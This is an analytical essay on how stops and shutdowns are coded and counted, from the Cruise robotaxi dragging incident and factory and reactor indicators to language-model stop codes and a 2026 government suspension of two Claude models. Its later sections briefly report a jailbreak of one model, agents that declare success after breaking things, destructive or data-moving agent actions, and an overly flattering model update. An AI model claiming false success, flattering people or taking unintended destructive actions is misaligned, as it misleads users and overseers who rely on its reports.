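The software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop in place. It moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath, Electrek (2024) reported. She survived with serious injuries. A car at that speed covers 20 feet in under two seconds, so even allowing for time to accelerate, a remote employee would have had little chance to intervene. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening.

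Pulling over is a reasonable response to a real side collision, because a sideswiped car is usually safer out of traffic and there is seldom anyone beneath it. But the software had misclassified this impact as a side collision, and the designers had made the car's response depend heavily on that label. The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead and then lost track of her. A rule that keeps the car still whenever a tracked pedestrian disappears close to it could have prevented the dragging, however the software classified the impact.

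Under R157, a single malfunction in perception should not lead to a hazardous event. R157 did not apply to a robotaxi on city streets, but the principle is relevant. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reported that Exponent found the car had wrongly identified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and its own position. The first two errors may well have had a common source, since a person low against the front of a car is hard for its sensors to detect. Designers who guard against one error at a time can miss a situation that causes several at once.

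### What the recall changed

Cruise filed a safety recall on November 7, 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, later said that a fault in the Collision Detection Subsystem could make a car try to pull over after a crash "instead of remaining stationary". The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to *NHTSA Recall #23E086000*. Cruise sent the new software over the air to its test cars with human supervisors and promised to fix the driverless cars before they returned to service.

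The update was meant to keep cars from pulling over after collisions when they should stay put. Engineers can do this by improving how the subsystem classifies an impact, or by making the car stay still when the type of impact is uncertain. The recall summary does not specify which Cruise did. The choice matters because even a better classifier will make some mistakes, and a more cautious response limits the harm from each one.

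### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's reporting of the crash was a separate failure from the software's. According to documents reviewed by Bloomberg News (Fortune, 2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The car did stop, but Cruise left out that it then moved again and dragged her. On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that the department's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

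The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging at several meetings, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing the crucial part, and nobody from the company described it aloud. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The finding about intent deserves some caution for that reason.

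Neither failure caused the other. The taxi had already moved by the next morning, so full disclosure then could not have prevented it. The recall could fix only the software, and even a perfect collision classifier would not have corrected the company's account of some other crash.

### When staying put is the wrong default

Whether a car should move after a collision depends partly on how likely it is that someone is trapped underneath. Let *p* be the software's estimate of that probability, *D* the harm of dragging the person, and *B* the harm of leaving the car where it is. Ignoring other dangers, staying put is better when *p* × *D* is greater than *B*, which means when *p* is greater than *B*/*D*. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking an ordinary lane, the car should stay still whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 10,000.

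On rail tracks with a train approaching, however, *B* may be about as large as *D*. The car should then move unless it is almost certain that someone is underneath. An emergency scene falls between the two cases, because a stationary car may be only a nuisance or may keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. California's immobilization reports cover both rail tracks and emergency scenes, but that information comes too late to affect the stop. A table that selects the response by type of collision alone will give the wrong response in some of these places, even if the software classifies every collision correctly.

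R157 takes some account of where the car stops. A minimum risk maneuver must end in the stopping area that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, which could be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. Systems that can't change lanes during the maneuver may stop in their own lane, but R157 limits them to 60 km/h. It evidently treats stopping in the travel lane as an inadequate fallback at higher speeds. R157 also addresses an easier problem than the designers of a city robotaxi face, because the permitted roads exclude pedestrians and a driver is available to handle events that the manufacturer failed to list.

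Adding locations to the table gives the software more to classify. A car has to recognize a rail crossing before it can apply a rule about one, and recognize an emergency scene before it gets too close to leave. The Cruise taxi had misjudged even its own position when it began to pull over.

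## Industrial machinery: stop codes, downtime categories and safety trips

Designers of factory machines, like those of self-driving cars, decide in advance how the equipment should stop for each kind of event. Factories also record reason codes for stops and use them to calculate productivity and safety figures. Choosing a different code can change these figures even when the equipment has not changed, so the category definitions matter.

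### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains how the company applies them to its robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the controller brings the robot to an orderly stop, then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, the robot stays on its trajectory as it comes to rest, and its motors stay powered.

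Cutting the power immediately is the simplest way to stop a machine, but it isn't always the quickest. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for some time without power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. Braking depends on a working motor and controller, however, so category 0 makes sense when either may have failed. Category 2 lets work resume quickly, but a fault could set the machine moving again. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, rules out category 2 for shutdowns in the event of danger. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the right category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do.

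The category does not identify the reason for the stop. A worker pressing the emergency button and a fault in the controller can both lead to a category 0 stop, so a maintenance team needs another code to tell them apart.

### Held, suspended, stopped and aborted

PackML (Packaging Machine Language) provides some of those codes. Production lines often combine machines from several suppliers, each with its own interface. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, explains in *4.2 PackML Overview* that PackML gives all of these machines the same set of states, commands and data fields. PackML began on packaging lines and has since spread to other kinds of production. Four of its states cover most interruptions.

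| State | Why the machine enters it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | A condition inside the machine | Its supply of film is running low |
| Suspended | A condition elsewhere on the line | The next machine has jammed |
| Stopped | A stop command | An operator ends production early |
| Aborted | An abort command | Somebody presses the emergency button |

The difference between held and suspended is useful because a single fault can halt a whole line. If a labeling machine breaks down, the bottle filler upstream has nowhere to send its bottles and the packing machine downstream has nothing to pack. Engineers call the filler "blocked" and the packer "starved". All three machines stop, but only the labeler is held while the other two are suspended, so a mechanic knows where to go. According to OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, a suspended machine typically restarts without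 an operator once the rest of the line is back to normal.

California's form for immobilized cars has no equivalent, so it can't show which car in a cluster was blocking the others.

hsu-aut's *industrialstandard-odp-packml*, a university group's model of the standard, traces the held state to an "internal issue" and the suspended state to an "external issue", but it traces both stopped and aborted to a command. The state alone does not show why somebody gave the command. The machine is in the same state whether the operator stopped it because of a strange noise or to go home.

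### Which alarm came first

PackML also has a field for the stop reason, which OPC Foundation's *6.3.4 PackMLAdminObjectType* defines as the first event captured when a machine aborts, holds, suspends or stops. Engineers call this a first-out fault. Recording it is useful because one problem often sets off many alarms within a second, and an operator who sees them all at once can't tell which came first.

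A carton jam in a packing machine can put four alarms on the operator's screen: a sensor at the entrance detects the jam, the motor draws too much current as it strains against the carton, the motor's power supply shuts itself off, and the next station detects that no cartons are arriving. First-out logic records the first of these faults, here the jam, as the stop reason. The controller checks its inputs in a rapid, repeating cycle and writes the code of the first fault it finds into an empty memory. Later alarms cannot overwrite that code, which stays there until somebody resets the machine.

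The logic depends on the sensors. Without a sensor at the entrance, the first alarm would be for excess current, and a mechanic might take apart a good motor. A slow temperature probe may detect a problem only after a fast pressure switch has detected the effects. If two faults appear within the same cycle, the stored code may depend only on the order in which the program checks them.

Even when first-out logic works perfectly, it identifies the trigger and not the root cause. The carton may have jammed because a guide rail was bent, which no sensor measures. PackML's designers advertise data for root cause analysis, and the first alarm is a good place to start, but someone still has to inspect the machine to find the bent rail.

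The designers have also disagreed about how much to store. Gawthrop (2022), in *DataType of PackMLAdminObjectType.StopReason is incorrect*, pointed out that PackML's 2015 edition defined the stop reason as a list, while the OPC Foundation's version held only one entry. A manager of the specification replied that users had cared only about the first fault, and that PackML's 2022 edition had also dropped the list. Storing one entry seems reasonable, since separate fields can store the current alarms and the alarm history. But a company that exports only the stop reason to its central database will lose the sequence of alarms, which an engineer would need to notice that the first one was misleading.

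### Downtime codes and availability

Factory managers want to know how much production they lose to each kind of stop. In Infor's factory-management software, each factory writes its own list of reasons for stops (Infor's *Machine stop reasons*), and the software links every reason to two shorter, fixed lists. Infor's *Stop classes* describes one of these lists, which helps identify the faulty machine on a line. Its entries are stop, blocked, starved and unknown. A stop that the equipment recorded automatically can stay "unknown" until an operator explains it.

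The other fixed list, Infor's *Stop types*, has a greater effect on a factory's results. It has nine entries, including planned, unplanned, breakdown, setup and excluded. Maintenance and training sessions are planned stops, while missing materials and power cuts are unplanned. Planned downtime does not affect a machine's availability, which is the share of its planned production time it spends running.

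In a 480-minute shift with 60 minutes of unplanned stops, availability is 420/480, or 87.5%. If somebody recodes 30 of those minutes as planned downtime, the planned production time falls to 450 minutes and availability rises to 420/450, or 93.3%. The machine still runs for 420 minutes and makes the same number of products.

Availability is one of three factors in overall equipment effectiveness, a common measure of factory performance. The others are performance, which compares the machine's actual speed with its design speed, and quality, the share of products without defects. Smith (2018), in *Implementing PackML PackTags*, reports that a number of manufacturers feed data from PackML machines into these calculations. The recorded data include stop reasons, stoppage times and units produced. If the machine in the example has a performance of 90% and a quality of 98%, the effect of recoding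 looks like this:

| Coding of the 60 minutes | Planned production time | Availability | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unplanned | 480 minutes | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| Half planned | 450 minutes | 93.3% | 82.3% |
| All planned | 420 minutes | 100% | 88.2% |

At a design speed of ten packs a minute, the machine makes about 3,700 good packs in all three cases.

There are good reasons to leave some stops out. A shift supervisor can't prevent a training session, and counting it against the machine would make the figure a poor guide to the machine's condition. The same is largely true when a machine stands idle because a neighboring machine has failed. Infor's *Examples for machine stop reason* codes a stop as "excluded" when a bottle-making machine cannot release its bottles because of trouble at the palletizer, which stacks finished goods. The palletizer's own record should then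 show the lost time. The same example files the stop under "upstream issues", although a palletizer is normally downstream of the machine that makes the bottles. Operators could presumably make the same mistake.

The harder problem is that "planned" has no clear boundary. Suppose an operator notices a fraying belt in the morning and a mechanic replaces it after lunch. The replacement was scheduled, but only that morning. The stop could reasonably be coded as planned or unplanned, and a manager has a reason to prefer "planned" if planned downtime doesn't count against their availability target.

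A second figure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment would reveal the difference. PackML machines can count the seconds they spend in each state and mode. Dividing the 420 minutes of actual production by the whole 480-minute shift gives 87.5%, however the operator codes the rest. If that ratio stays flat for a year while availability rises, the rise is probably due more to changes in how stops are coded than to changes in the machine.

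### Safe and dangerous failures

Factories and chemical plants also have protective systems whose only purpose is to shut equipment down. A boiler might have a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve that cuts off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. If the pressure really is too high, engineers call the event a genuine demand, and the resulting shutdown, or trip, is intended. If a broken sensor falsely reports high pressure, the valve also closes, and engineers call this a spurious trip.

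Both trips put out the burner and stop production, so engineers cannot tell from a log that records only "high pressure trip" which one occurred. They have to compare the reading with another instrument or test the sensor.

Safety engineers classify failures of a protective system by their effect on its ability to protect. exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), a position paper from a safety consultancy, defines a failure as safe if it puts the system into its fail-safe condition without a demand, and dangerous if it leaves the system unable to respond to a demand. It also separates failures that automatic diagnostics detect from those they miss.

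| Failure of the boiler's pressure sensor | Class |
|---|---|
| It reads too high and closes the fuel valve | Safe |
| It freezes at a normal reading, and diagnostics notice | Dangerous detected |
| It freezes at a normal reading, and diagnostics miss it | Dangerous undetected |

The undetected dangerous failure is the worst of these because the boiler runs normally until an engineer tests the sensor or the pressure rises. Records of stops are no help in finding such failures, since the faulty system stops the boiler less often than it should.

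### The safe failure fraction

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses these classes to limit how far designers can rely on a single device. The relevant measure is the safe failure fraction. Electropedia's *safe failure fraction*, an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the share of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

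safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + all dangerous)

Suppose a device has 200 safe failures, 200 dangerous detected failures and 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours of operation. Its safe failure fraction is 400/500, or 80%. A higher fraction can permit a higher safety rating with the same redundancy (spare equipment that keeps the protection working after a fault).

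Many failures inside an electronic device don't affect its protective function. A capacitor may drift slightly from its rated value, or a status light may burn out. Suppose the device also has 500 such failures per billion hours. If its designer counts them as safe, the fraction becomes 900/1,000, or 90%, but the device still has 100 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. A designer could also raise the fraction by adding parts unrelated to safety.

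The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 closed this route by changing the definitions. According to Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, an article on a chip maker's engineering site, a failure now counts as safe only if it makes the system trip or makes a trip more likely. The edition also added two classes. A "no effect" failure occurs in a part that helps to perform the safety function but has no direct effect on it, and a "no part" failure occurs in a component that plays no role in it. Neither counts in the numerator or the denominator, so the device in the example goes back to 80%. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, a handbook summary, also limits "safe" to failures that force a safe state, such as a spurious trip, but describes this as a matter of emphasis, which suggests that some engineers had already read the first edition this way.

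The fix did not reach every industry at once. Process plants such as refineries have their own standard, IEC 61511, which refers to the tables in IEC 61508. exida argued in 2010 that this reference was to the older edition of IEC 61508 and did not carry over automatically to the new one. The standard for cars, ISO 26262, has no class for failures without effect. Analog Devices notes that car engineers typically count these failures as safe, so a chip fault classed as "no effect" in a factory can be classed as "safe" in a car.

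The new classes are also still disputed. Analog Devices gives the example of a chip that fails dangerously if its connection to electrical ground breaks. A designer can make the chip safer by adding a second ground pin, so that both must break before the protection fails. But the 2010 definition of a dangerous failure includes any failure that makes the safety function less likely to work, and losing either pin arguably does that. If a broken pin accounts for 20 of the 100 dangerous undetected failures in the earlier example, a second pin adds another 20, and the fraction drops from 80% to 400/520, or about 77%, even though the chip is safer. The designer could argue instead that losing one of two pins has no direct effect, which would remove both pins from the calculation and raise the fraction. The text of the standard supports either reading.

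The new definition also doesn't stop a designer from raising the fraction by adding spurious trips. If the device had 500 more failures that shut the boiler down for no reason, they would count as safe failures under the 2010 edition, and the fraction would again be 90%. Few customers would buy such a device, since every trip interrupts production.

IEC 61508 limits the damage by also setting targets for how often a system may fail dangerously. Adding harmless failures to the count doesn't help to meet them. The 2010 edition also introduced an alternative called Route 2H. According to the O'Reilly summary, it drops the safe failure fraction if the system has enough redundancy and users have supplied adequate data on how often the equipment fails. This seems a better basis than a ratio because it starts from what happened in real plants, but it works only if those plants record their failures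 accurately.

### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

Failures that cause spurious trips raise a device's safe failure fraction, but they can lower a nuclear reactor's rating from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of the NRC's performance indicators counts scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns, and a scram caused by a false signal counts the same as any other. A sudden shutdown disturbs the plant and puts demands on the systems that cool the reactor.

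The detailed rules appear in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, developed with the regulator's staff. The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

value = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours during which the reactor was critical

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% availability. In the guideline's worked example, a reactor with 6 scrams in 8,183 critical hours has a value of 5.1. If the reactor was critical for fewer than 2,400 hours, the NRC shows no value, because a single scram could make a good plant look bad.

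Both automatic and manual scrams count, whether the cause is an equipment failure, a human error or a false signal. A scram also counts if it happens during a risky procedure in which one was likely but not intended. Planned tests do not count, nor do manual scrams that complete a normal shutdown at 35% power or less. The guideline also exempts shutdowns in anticipation of outside events, such as a tornado that threatens the power lines.

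A companion indicator for unplanned changes in power solves the problem of the fraying belt. It covers changes of more than 20% of full power and counts them as unplanned if they begin less than 72 hours after someone discovered the abnormal condition, however carefully the staff planned the change in the meantime. Plants need logs, meeting minutes or similar evidence of when the discovery took place. The 72-hour limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a factory could adopt a similar rule for its downtime codes, and managers would then have much less room to argue that a breakdown was planned.

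NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the regulator set the thresholds for scrams and what they mean.

| Value | Band | Basis for the threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 | Green | – | No additional oversight |
| Above 3.0 | White | About 95% of plants had values in the green band | Oversight may increase |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | Chance of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | NRC takes specific actions |
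| Above 25.0 | Red | Chance of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The upper thresholds come from models of how accidents develop, which gives them a much firmer basis than most targets for stops. The lowest threshold is based on a comparison with other plants. Even a red value does not mean that the public is at undue risk, because the NRC set the thresholds with some margin.

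The indicator is only a modest guide to how well a plant is run. The NRC tested its first set of indicators on 17 reactors it had already rated. The indicators could generally separate the poor performers from the superior ones but were less effective for those in the middle. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the earlier ratings most closely. Plants submit the data every quarter, and the NRC verifies them through inspections. San Francisco wanted this kind of check for robotaxi reports but did not get it.

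Even if the indicator stays green, every unplanned scram leads at least to a follow-up inspection, according to Riti (2026), writing for the industry association in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*. The paper proposes abolishing a separate indicator for scrams with complications, partly because its definition keeps causing confusion. That indicator accounted for four of the eight requests for clarification that plants had submitted since 2022.

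The NRC is changing how it responds to white and yellow values. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that in January the Commission approved revisions to the Action Matrix, the table that links a plant's results to the regulator's response, including new criteria for plants with several white results. In March the Commission voted for a leaner system of oversight. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this and related changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. With fewer inspection hours, the regulator may rely more on the plants' own figures.

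### Would counting discourage a prudent shutdown?

Shortly before the indicator came into use in April 2000, some industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) summarizes their concern that this could lead managers and operators to hesitate when they should shut the reactor down in an emergency. Test drivers of self-driving cars had a similar incentive to delay taking over when every takeover counted against their company.

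At a plant with 8,000 critical hours in the past year, each scram adds 0.875 to the indicator. Three scrams give a value of 2.6, which is green, and a fourth raises it to 3.5, which is white. An operator who knows this has a reason to hope that a fourth scram won't be necessary.

But waiting is a poor strategy, because an automatic scram counts as much as a manual one. The operator gains only if the trouble passes without a scram. If the NRC left out manual scrams, a plant could keep its indicator low by having operators shut the reactor down just before the automatic system did. Earlier shutdowns might be safer, but the indicator would no longer measure how often the plant got into trouble.

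The industry proposed a replacement indicator that avoided the word "scram" and would have counted unplanned shutdowns that took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the first step. The NRC tested it at volunteer plants for six months from October 2000. According to NRC (2002), the 13 pilot plants reported the same eight events under both definitions. NRC staff then reviewed the 92 scrams that the whole industry had reported in 2000, before the trial, and found that the new indicator would probably have missed 13 of them, or about 14%. A simple clarification would have allowed six of the 13 to be counted, but the working group could not find one for the other seven.

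The replacement did not remove the incentive to hesitate either, since a prompt manual shutdown still counted. It may have added a new one, because an operator who took 16 minutes to shut down could have kept the event out of the figures. The NRC kept the old indicator, and was probably right to, since the alternative recorded less and did not fix the problem. The NRC's account of the trial does not mention any operator who delayed a scram to protect the figures, but this is weak reassurance, since an operator who had done so would be unlikely to report it.

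### Controllers that learn

Engineers wrote most of these lists for controllers that do not learn. In its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) lists microprocessors and programmable controllers as typical equipment. It lists ladder diagrams, a graphical language that imitates relay circuits, as a typical way to program them. An engineer can read such a program and work out what it will do. A controller trained on data fits the framework poorly in at least one respect, although IEC expresses confidence in the introduction that the framework can accommodate future developments.

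Such a controller can make a bad decision while every component works. The safe failure fraction doesn't count these decisions because it covers only random hardware failures. A camera system that learned from too few pictures of gloved hands might miss a worker's glove every time and still have a safe failure fraction of 99%. The IEC treats design errors as systematic faults and accepts that engineers generally cannot calculate how likely such faults are. It relies instead on rules for careful engineering, many of which assume that somebody can inspect the logic. ISO and the IEC published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI systems in 2024, but technical reports offer guidance, not requirements.

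Stop codes can similarly miss bad decisions by a learned controller. If the controller gradually pushes a machine too hard, the first alarm will be an overload, and the stop code will identify the motor as the cause. A factory could add "bad decision by the controller" to its list, but the machine could select that code only if it had an independent way to recognize a bad decision.

Protective trips carry over to AI systems better, because they don't depend on how the controller reached its decision. The boiler's fuel valve closes at the same pressure whether a conventional program or a neural network is running the burner. But trips work only when a sensor can measure the danger. A sorting robot that puts the wrong medicine into a box exceeds no limit on pressure, speed or force, so it keeps running and there is no stop to assign a code to.

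## Stop codes in language models and the withdrawal of whole models

A language model stops at the end of every reply. When a developer's program sends a request through the model's programming interface, it gets back the reply, normally with a short code that records why the reply ended. These codes work well for determining what the program should do next, but they are much less useful as evidence that the model did its job. They also don't cover the withdrawal of a whole model.

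A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software checks whether the model has produced the special token that ends its turn, whether the reply has reached its maximum length, and whether the text contains a phrase the developer chose as a stopping point. The model can also pause to request a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, and a separate safety filter can cut the reply off. The stop code normally records which of these triggers came first.

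### Three lists compared

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop codes for the company's Claude models. OpenAI's *Chat* lists five, including an outdated one for tool calls. Google's *FinishReason*, in the documentation for its app-building platform Firebase, lists 20.

| Why the reply ended | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
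| Natural end | end_turn | stop | STOP | Use the reply |
| Developer's stop phrase | stop_sequence | stop | STOP | Check which phrase it was |
| Length limit | max_tokens | length | MAX_TOKENS | Raise the limit or continue the reply |
| Model's working memory full | model_context_window_exceeded | No separate code | No separate code | Treat the reply as cut off |
| Tool call | tool_use | tool_calls | None for an ordinary call | Run the tool and return the result |
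| Too many rounds of tool use | pause_turn | None | TOO_MANY_TOOL_CALLS | Send the reply back so the model can continue |
| Refusal or safety filter | refusal | content_filter | SAFETY, BLOCKLIST, PROHIBITED_CONTENT and others | Read the category and retry on another model |
| Anything else | None | None | OTHER, UNKNOWN | – |

If a developer picks "END" as a stop phrase and the model writes that word in the middle of an answer, Anthropic's stop code shows that the phrase ended the reply, while OpenAI returns the same code as for a finished reply. Developers also need to handle the length code with care, because the limit can cut a tool call in half. Anthropic tells them to repeat the request with a higher limit in that case.

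According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a reply from the company's newer interface includes a reason for stopping only if it is incomplete, so a reply that ends naturally has none. A failed request has one of 21 error codes.

### How the lists grew

An older copy of Google's list, in Google's *Method*, had seven codes. Of the codes added since, five concern image generation and three concern tool calls that went wrong. OpenAI's list of reasons for incomplete replies has apparently grown from two to four. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* has only the length limit and the content filter. The current list adds a limit on messages and "steered", which applies when a program sends the model new input while it is still answering. According to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, Anthropic introduced the refusal code for streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece, with its Claude 4 models.

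Each new stop code makes counts harder to compare over time. If Google gives invalid tool calls their own code, a developer may see fewer stops coded "other" the next month even if the model hasn't changed.

Google's residual codes have also changed meaning. The older list defined "other" as "Unknown reason", while Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a separate list of 11 codes, defines it as all other reasons. The UN's statisticians advise keeping these two meanings apart. The Firebase list's "unknown" code means that the server returned a value the app's software doesn't yet support, so a sudden rise in that code calls for a software update rather than an investigation of the model.

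Software without such a fallback may crash when it receives a new code. Anthropic's sample program instead treats every code it doesn't recognize as a natural end. If a developer copied it, their software could present a reply that stopped for some new reason as finished.

### What a safety code leaves out

OpenAI's chat code for its content filter does not identify the rule that the filter applied. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and "general harms" for other policy areas. If a refusal fits none of these, the category stays empty, which in effect creates a second residual category alongside "general harms".

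Even a specific category identifies only a policy area. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category, and useful life science work the biological one. A developer therefore can't treat the number of cyber refusals as the number of attempted attacks.

The category also affects whether the customer is charged. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, competing models or extracted reasoning, because it has measured few false positives in those categories. It does not charge for them in the cyber and general categories. This is a sensible use of a reason code, since customers don't pay for the refusals that are more likely to be mistaken.

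Refusals are easy to undercount. They are returned as successful responses, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss them. A developer can also have Anthropic's servers retry a refused request on another model. If the second model answers, the reply has the ordinary stop code for a natural end, and only other fields show that the first model declined. If the first model declines 40 of 1,000 requests and the second answers 36 of those, the final codes show 4 refusals, a rate of 0.4% instead of 4%. For about an hour afterwards, the servers may also send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, so any that the first model would have refused are not counted as its refusals.

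Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic's refusal code comes from safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. If Claude itself declines in ordinary prose, the reply presumably ends naturally. OpenAI's chat interface puts the model's own refusals in a separate field from the filter's code, while its newer interface treats some policy blocks as errors. A table of refusal rates built from the codes alone would mix decisions by models with decisions by filters.

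OpenAI also has an error code for a "misalignment policy violation". Its subtypes are potentially unintended data transfer, data access and destructive activity, plus "other". Factory lists have no code for a bad decision by the controller. This one comes close, since it concerns what the model was doing and not only what the user asked for. But because the activity is only "potentially" unintended, the code records a suspicion, and somebody still has to find out whether the user wanted, for example, files to be deleted.

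### Agents that stop too early or too late

The stop code for a natural end means only that the model produced the token that ends its turn. The code is the same whether an agent has fixed a bug, broken something else and declared success, or given up and apologized.

Anthropic warns that Claude can return an empty reply, two or three tokens long, with the code for a natural end. This typically happens after a tool has returned its result. The developer's program may cause it by adding a line of text after every tool result, a pattern that leads the model to end its turn where the user's text would normally come. Anthropic advises developers to remove the extra text and, if that fails, to send a new message such as "Please continue". Resending the empty reply won't work, because the model has already treated its turn as complete.

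Other agents fail to stop. They may repeat the same search or keep rechecking finished work until they reach a limit. Anthropic's servers pause a reply after 10 rounds of tool use by default, but the company recommends letting the model continue. Its sample program continues for up to five requests, or about 50 rounds in all. A developer who left out the five-request limit could keep a stuck agent running indefinitely.

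A model's stop code may not show that the whole agent has reached a limit. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a guide for people who build agents, treats the limit on turns separately, and the model's last stop code may still indicate a natural end. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, handles this better by putting stop codes for the model and the agent in one list, with separate codes for the model's own length limit and for the developer's limits on turns, tokens and attempts to produce output in a required format.

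A run can also end without a stop code. *Gemini-3.6-flash returns HTTP 200 with no final text*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes complex requests that combined web search with reading web pages. Some ended with the code for too many tool calls, and others came back marked as successful but with no answer and no finish reason. A single report doesn't show how common the problem is. According to Google's documentation, an empty finish reason means the model has not stopped, so a program that relied on this could wait for an answer that never comes.

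Stop codes alone therefore can't measure how often agents succeed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which 80 end naturally and 20 hit a limit. Tests might show that the agent got 15 of the 80 wrong or left them unfinished, and that it had already completed 5 of the 20 when it ran out of turns. The success rate is 70%, but counting every natural ending as a success would give 80%. An engineer who investigated only the 20 runs that hit a limit would miss half of the 30 failures. The tests have to check the result, for example by running the repaired software.

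### Four ways to withdraw a model

A company or a government can also stop a model for all its users at once. Anthropic attaches stop codes only to successful responses, and a request to a withdrawn model presumably returns an error, so the withdrawal would appear in a log of stop codes only as a gap.

| Kind of withdrawal | Who decides | Usual grounds | Must something have gone wrong in use? | How it ends |
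|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Developer | The new version behaves badly | Yes | An older version returns |
| Scheduled retirement | Developer | Age, cost or a better successor | No | Usually it doesn't |
| Precautionary hold | Developer | Worrying tests or weak safeguards | No, the model is not yet on general release | Release, or cancellation |
| Government order | Public authority | Whatever the law allows, such as national security | No | The authority lifts the order |

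A rollback is the closest to an ordinary incident, as when OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. A retirement doesn't require a failure, and customers usually have time to prepare. A hold may prevent harm, but outsiders may never learn about it. An order can arrive without warning, and the company that receives it may not know exactly why it was issued.

### The June 2026 order

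At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, which it considered necessary to ensure compliance, and left its other models running. It gave this account the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

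CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. "Government order" is therefore an accurate code for the suspension of foreign users but an incomplete one for that of Americans, who lost access because the company had to comply at once and presumably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises companies to consider whether they need controls of this kind. Such controls might have made the stop much smaller.

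The grounds are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

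This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models made available again, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every company had to recall models over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That argument depends on the jailbreak being as narrow as Anthropic believed.

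The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The stop had lasted less than three weeks.

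In industrial safety terms, the withdrawal could have been a spurious trip or a response to a real danger. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, which would make it spurious. The end of the restrictions doesn't show which it was, because a review can end when it finds no danger or when a real danger has been removed. The NRC's count of reactor scrams doesn't require this distinction because it includes false alarms.

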